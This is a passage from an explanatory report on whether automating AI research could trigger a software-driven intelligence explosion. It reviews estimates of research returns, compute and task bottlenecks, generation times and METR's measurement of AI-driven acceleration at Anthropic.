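Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if the paper-based estimates were right. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume full automation and start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This requires r to stay the same and nothing else to slow progress.

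The calculation depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.7, meaning that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, it takes about 32 months. This is still very fast, but people would have roughly twice as long to notice and respond as they would with a λ of 1.40.

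The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any one-off jump at full automation.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The estimates so far use a single measure of AI software quality, which implies that enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's model instead separates efficiency (the work that a unit of compute does on automated tasks) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all).

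In this model, progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency rises but capability lags, AI systems do their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people hold up progress. If capability rises but efficiency lags, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the number of AI workers doesn't grow. Tadepalli gives each a return like r, and the lower return determines the long-run outcome.

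He calculates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test, which has improved at 1.17 a year after adjusting for better hardware. The other three estimates concern training. One is only 0.09, from a study that retrained older designs and found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the computer. The return would be about 1.2 if that estimate were dropped and its weight shared between the other two training estimates, and 0.1 if it were the only estimate used.

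Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from data on task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

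That result is less secure than it looks, because the estimate of how much work each doubling automates comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. None of them took people longer than 18.5 hours, so research projects that last for months are not represented. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return.

Tadepalli's 49% comes from 200,000 simulations, which divide as follows:

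| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, and progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

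Efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The rest comes from interactions between efficiency and those inputs. None of Tadepalli's simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from company data is similarly sensitive to efficiency progress, although it uses a different model.

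The model has large gaps. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, and it never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. If an AI had better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, the model would count that only as greater efficiency. The growth rates also come from different years.

### How far progress would go

The amount of progress depends on the starting value of r, the initial jump in speed and the height of the ceiling. In Forethought's other 2025 paper, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden ran simulations using Forethought's ranges for the jump and the ceiling, and a starting r between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

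They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, which came partly from more compute, although all of the progress in the simulation comes from software.

A simplified version shows how the three quantities interact. Suppose efficiency has recently doubled every six months, the initial jump is eightfold, and the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, or about 36 doublings. Assume also that λ is 1, that r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, and that the pace is constant within each doubling.

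| r at the start | Doublings before progress stops accelerating | Doublings in the first year | Improvement in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 3 | about 9-fold |
| 0.7 | none | 6 | about 60-fold |
| 1.2 | 6 | 17 | about 100,000-fold |
| 3.6 | 26 | 36 | close to the ceiling |

The last row is hard to believe. Its first 26 doublings take less than two months, and the shortest takes under three minutes, which is too short to train or test anything. These conditions are well outside those in which the rule might apply.

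At the median r of 1.2, the feedback adds little in the first year. Steady progress at eight times the recent pace, with no acceleration, would give 16 doublings in that year, only one fewer than in the table. An r of 1.2 maintains the initial speed for a while, but that speed comes from the jump. With the same r, a twofold jump would give about five doublings in the first year, and a 32-fold jump about 22. The size of the jump therefore matters about as much as r over the first year, and historical estimates of r provide no information about the jump's size.

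### What estimates on both sides of 1 allow

Most published central estimates of r are above 1, but this is weak evidence because so many of them share a method and a data source. The best single dataset, from chess, gives a value below 1. There are also two known errors: leaving out progress after training biases estimates downward, and crediting software with gains that needed bigger computers biases them upward. More papers of the same kind would narrow the intervals without removing either error.

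If most of the efficiency gains since 2012 could have happened without growing compute, the estimates imply that the returns to AI software research are well above the 0.25 to 0.32 found for the economy as a whole. It would then be surprising if the feedback fizzled as abruptly as it would with returns that low. The main weakness in this inference is that the gains may have depended on growing compute.

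Growth would be steady only if r were almost exactly 1. At most values in a range from 0.5 to 2, progress would clearly speed up or slow down, so estimates scattered around 1 are not a forecast of steady growth.

Whether r is just above or just below the threshold of 1 matters less than people debating it suggest. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month, λ is 1 and r stays constant. Software then becomes a thousand times better in about 11 months if r is 0.96, and in about 9 months if r is 1.04. The first is technically a fizzle and the second an explosion, but people living through them would have trouble telling them apart. The same improvement takes little more than three months if r is 2 and 85 years if r is 0.5, and historical data cannot yet rule out either value.

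## Could compute, time or tasks that resist automation stop the feedback?

Historical estimates of r come from years when AI companies were adding both researchers and chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the AI workforce would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. Training runs would still take time, people might still have to do some of the work, and good training data might run short. The growth rule leaves out all of these limits, so an r above 1 does not guarantee that progress would accelerate.

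### How well labour can replace compute

AI researchers use compute to test their ideas. How much a fixed supply would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers with little compute might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits how much research gets done.

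Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
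|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, no number of AI researchers can more than double research effort.

The condition for a software-driven intelligence explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning each improvement makes the next easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

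They estimated σ by comparing compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and come from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). In their baseline model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At this estimate, compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

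Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. If both grow tenfold, the company can run no more experiments than before. In this model σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

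The two models give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that the buyer cannot do without it.

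The data are not good enough to distinguish reliably between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In effect, the near-zero result shows only that headcount hardly varied with relative wages after accounting for the size of training runs.

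The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Such an error would cancel out if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The baseline result is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

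Ho and Whitfill took the middle case, σ = 1, and corrected their own estimates of r for fixed compute. Compute's share of research spending is about two thirds, so they multiplied r by one minus that share, or one third. This lowers the estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and from 0.96 to 0.32 for OpenAI's company data. Every central estimate is then below 1, and r would have to be above 3 before the correction for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson corrected less strongly for the same problem by halving their range.

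This is the strongest numerical argument for a fizzle, but it depends on σ being close to 1, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates is. If their estimate of 2.58 is right, the correction shrinks as AI labour grows, and the original r applies in the long run. If σ is near zero, the correction is far too small.

Much may depend on how well small experiments predict what works in large ones. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. If this ability stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether growth explodes. But if AI systems kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments could grow on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems would be no better at it than people. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but consider it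 unsettled whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by varying labour and compute separately across research teams. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

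Compute can also limit how useful a discovery is once someone has made it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company has more compute. Automated researchers could go on finding better algorithms in this situation, but their own abilities would stop improving.

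### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project finishes in 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. If AI does 95 days' worth of the work ten times faster, the whole project runs about 6.9 times faster.

The formula behind this arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor S, the whole speeds up by

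1 / (1 − f + f/S).

However large S becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up, AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI handles 80% of the work, making it faster soon adds very little to the overall speedup. Automating more tasks helps much more. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of work still left to people, so it doubles each time that share halves.

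Amdahl's law treats every task as indispensable, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of zero between tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats how much AI speeds up a field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are weaker where extra work on automated tasks can make up for scarce human work. For example, if people are better than AI at picking promising ideas, a laboratory short of people might have AI systems test fifty mediocre ideas instead.

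This kind of replacement has limits. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. If the remaining tasks require more ability than AI systems have, running more copies won't complete them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examined whether such bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. In their model, progress in one research sector, such as software or hardware, helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. The model's growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

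In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's quantities grew to infinity. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

Contrary to a simple reading of Amdahl's law, these results show that some tasks that are hard to automate need not stop an explosion, but they don't show that automation will advance fast enough to cause one. The simulation also includes growth in hardware and the economy, so it doesn't test whether software alone could produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

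Even if AI can do research without people, it may be much better at some parts than at others. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, perfecting that one at most doubles overall efficiency. Progress would accelerate and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Records of which kinds of algorithm improve fastest with AI's help would show whether an acceleration was likely to be a spurt.

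### How long each round takes

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so at most four such runs can follow one another in a year. If each run produces a model twice as good as the last, four runs a year improve quality 16-fold every year. Progress accelerates only if the runs get shorter or each run multiplies quality by more than the one before did.

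AI systems might shorten the wait for a new model to train by making training more efficient, or avoid it by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

Ord studied what the length of a round means for the most extreme kind of growth, in which the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which it passes every finite level. In the growth rule with r fixed above 1, growth always has such a date. Ord shows that this depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Real feedback goes in rounds, and each takes a certain amount of time, the generation time. He proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if both of these conditions hold:

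1. Generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

Three sequences of generation times show how demanding the first condition is:

| Generation times in months | Total for 10 rounds | For 100 rounds | For endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … (halving) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
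| 12, 6, 4, 3, … (12 divided by the round's number) | 35 | 62 | no limit |
| 12, 6, 3, 3, … (never below 3) | 42 | 312 | no limit |

In the first row, a gain of one point per round passes every level within 24 months. In the other two, even enormous gains per round don't pass every level by any date, because only finitely many rounds are complete by then. Ord concludes that the asymptote comes almost entirely from shortening the rounds.

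Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects scaffold improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

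Growth can be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote. If a score of 10 roughly squares in every round, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Even if every round takes the same time, this outpaces any exponential, but the score is finite on every date. Ord also gives a gentler example, in which software improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times better, and the curve never becomes vertical.

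In the continuous equations that economists use, growth of this kind occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as when each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. But once Ord accounts for the length of rounds, this kind of growth becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

Ord's theorem therefore rules out only an outcome that hardly anyone expected, and an intelligence explosion remains possible. The theorem does show that generation times are worth tracking, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of training in which models learn from checkable tasks. Tracking doubling times instead would not be enough, because they can also fall when generations stay the same length and gains get larger. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would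 bring a decade of progress every year.

### How much research can happen at once

A larger workforce helps only if its members can do different useful things at the same time. The growth rule sets no limit on how many researchers can do so. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

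In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". His model limits research effort to whichever is scarcer, that technology or the researchers and compute.

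If r is above 1, the outcome in his model depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without continuing to raise it. If r is below 1, there is no explosion in his model either, so historical estimates of r are better at ruling out an explosion than at predicting one.

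Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion. AI systems doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing human labour with AI could greatly increase, once, the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

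He says that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit on parallel work rises, and suggests measuring it with AI agent teams of different sizes. A forecast that multiplies the workforce a thousandfold but leaves λ unchanged probably overestimates the speed of progress, and without such measurements we don't know by how much.

### Where results are quick to check

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and from examples people wrote for them. Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, the internet will not add new data fast enough after 2028 for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

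In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model produce its own attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on the ones that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and soon see whether the result is better. In biology, experiments may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, and the results are noisier and more expensive.

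A shortage of data might therefore limit what the feedback improves without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback needs only the narrow ones. AI systems could become excellent at making training more efficient while improving slowly at work that has no quick test. Ord similarly argues that a measure such as computing efficiency could rise sharply without AI becoming better than people at everything.

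Narrow and general progress may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns well from very little data, which would speed up progress everywhere. But AI research also includes judgements that take a long time to check, such as which new approach deserves a year of work. If progress comes to depend on those judgements, slow feedback would hold back the narrow capabilities too.

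Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found most improvements in algorithms had the same effect as more data, so a shortage of data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress was really progress in data. To Cunningham and colleagues, filtering internet text seems like a one-time gain, while AI systems could help build new training tasks indefinitely. Training models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, would help separate the contributions of algorithms and data.

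### Chips as a second feedback

The stock of chips is growing, although holding it fixed makes the mathematics simpler. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year. AI can add to this growth by helping to design better chips and build more factories, and by generating the revenue that pays for both.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback would be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself:

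- about 50% for software
- about 65% for chip technology
- about 80% for chip production

These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, so their exact values mean little, but their order is reasonable. Making more of an existing chip takes no new ideas, so it doesn't get harder as ideas become harder to find. In chip research, diminishing returns have historically been much weaker than in other sectors, according to World Commerce Review.

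Feedbacks that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can also do so together. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition that progress accelerates if the feedbacks' contributions add up to more than 1. Suppose software contributes 0.6, the training compute and data that AI revenue pays for contribute 0.3, and the extra compute for research contributes 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, although the software feedback alone would have died out.

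The stronger feedbacks are also slower. Companies can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while new chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord uses this as an example of shrinking generation times, but notes that practical limits restrict how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips, and that each generation has needed more labour and money than the last.

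Hardware growth can also face political and financial obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that investment in compute may outgrow what the economy can pay for.

If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a company with a constant share of it would have about eleven times as much compute after two years. It could then run more experiments and use algorithms that work well only at larger scales. A fizzle caused by a shortage of compute might therefore be temporary.

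## What does partly automated AI research show so far?

The leading AI companies already run part of the feedback loop, with AI systems doing much of the research work and people directing it. Like the unfinished pile in Chicago, this process may be below its critical point and still give useful measurements. Some show how much of the work AI does and others show how fast the models are improving, but it is harder to measure whether each improvement speeds up the next.

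### Counting the work

Chan and colleagues collected figures that AI companies reported about their own work. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

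None of these figures measures how fast research runs. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would run 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The trend is also hard to extend from two points. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% around November 2027, while a logistic (S-shaped) curve through the same points reaches 92% by January 2027.

Counts of code are the least informative evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If releases grow as a fixed power of coding activity, that power is about a quarter, so doubling coding activity brings 19% more releases. AI research may convert code into results at a better rate, because an AI company can often test a change as soon as it exists,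 but we can't infer that rate from the 80% figure alone.

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps them. One Anthropic survey suggested that a model called Mythos made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for basic facts about the survey, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted from its own earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

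### METR's measurement of the pace

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of two or three full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

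The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

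The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

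METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, in which case AI's help alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks something other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life."

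Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These make up most of the component evidence that would help to tell a fizzle from an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

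Anthropic may have had reason to want a finding of rapid progress, since it was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

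The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether a company has passed 2. Also, 2 is not the threshold for an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether the pace keeps rising.

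### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling is a much bigger deal than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works back from the overall pace to the effect on researchers:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Compute did not speed up, so software has to account for the whole increase. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must have tripled. If software contributed two thirds, it must have risen 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
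2. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of it, researchers need more help than they did at the start, so Cotra puts today's figure at about 10.

She uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that every researcher works as if ten days passed for each day outside. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

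The result depends mostly on the second step. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one third in OpenAI's research, which means that increasing research output two to three times requires 8 to 27 times as much labour. If researchers can easily make up for scarce compute, the required increase is smaller. The match with the staff's own figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, given METR's doubts about such surveys.

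Her third step is the most relevant to the feedback. The number of human staff grows at roughly the old rate, so the pace can stay doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing. If AI gave researchers a fixed amount of help and never improved, the pace would gradually fall back towards the old one as ideas got harder to find. A doubled pace that lasts for years would therefore show that some feedback is occurring, but not that it is strong enough to cause an explosion.

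### The threshold

Chan and colleagues treat a software-driven intelligence explosion as possible only if each extra point of AI capability raises research productivity by more than a certain threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that threshold at 15% in July 2026.

With staff and compute fixed, each further point takes more research than the last. At the threshold, the extra help from AI exactly offsets this increase, so a threshold of 15% implies that each point takes about 15% more research than the one before.

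Each point gained was measured to make research about 9% more productive. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive, but the next point would be four times as hard to gain, so it would take 1.7 times as long. Progress would slow even as AI made research much more productive. This is why Chan and colleagues could conclude in September that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, even though AI was already writing most of the code. They added that the gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

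METR's later finding does not show whether Anthropic has passed this threshold, because that also depends on how much AI had to improve to produce the speed-up. Suppose AI has made research at Anthropic three times as productive. If models gained 13 points on the index over that time, each point raised productivity by 9%. If they gained only 8 points, each raised it by 15%.

### Naam's case that the loop is weak

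The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, since going from 9% to 15% requires feedback only 1.7 times as strong.

Naam argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks, and that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam sees this rising difficulty as a reason to expect that AI's help will not be enough. Cotra starts from almost the same premise, but the pace doubled anyway, which she sees as a reason to think that AI must already be helping a great deal.

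In September, Naam could also argue that there were no signs of acceleration. METR published its measurement less than six weeks later. The data from public models had left room for Naam's view because, as Mowshowitz explains, they could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the data from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. He also points out that forecasters who followed the subject closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

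This removes one reason to believe Naam's main claim but doesn't refute the claim, because progress can speed up temporarily even when the feedback loop is weak. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he called for better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was agnostic and thought people would "just have to wait and see."

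Salvaggio accepts that models have improved at the tasks METR measured but doubts that those are the right tasks. Benchmarks favour problems with answers that a computer can check, and developers train models on those same problems. He describes a study from summer 2026 that tested something closer to real research. The researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design and run the experiments, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They didn't take in feedback, and they kept going when an approach was obviously fruitless.

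That result fits METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important parts of training on its own. If progress comes to depend on choosing hypotheses and knowing when to start again, the loop will stay weak until AI learns to do both. But the study does not contradict the doubling, because people at Anthropic still make those decisions while AI speeds up the rest of the work.

Some sceptics point to ordinary workplaces, where AI seems to change much less. Patel (2026) partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but has long argued that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The gap between coding activity and software releases also supports the sceptics on this point. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, where METR measured the finished models.

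### Speed-ups with other causes

Growth can accelerate for reasons unrelated to feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examines the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth sped up.

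A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. One company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. An index that follows the best model from any company could speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR's figure for Anthropic alone avoids this problem.

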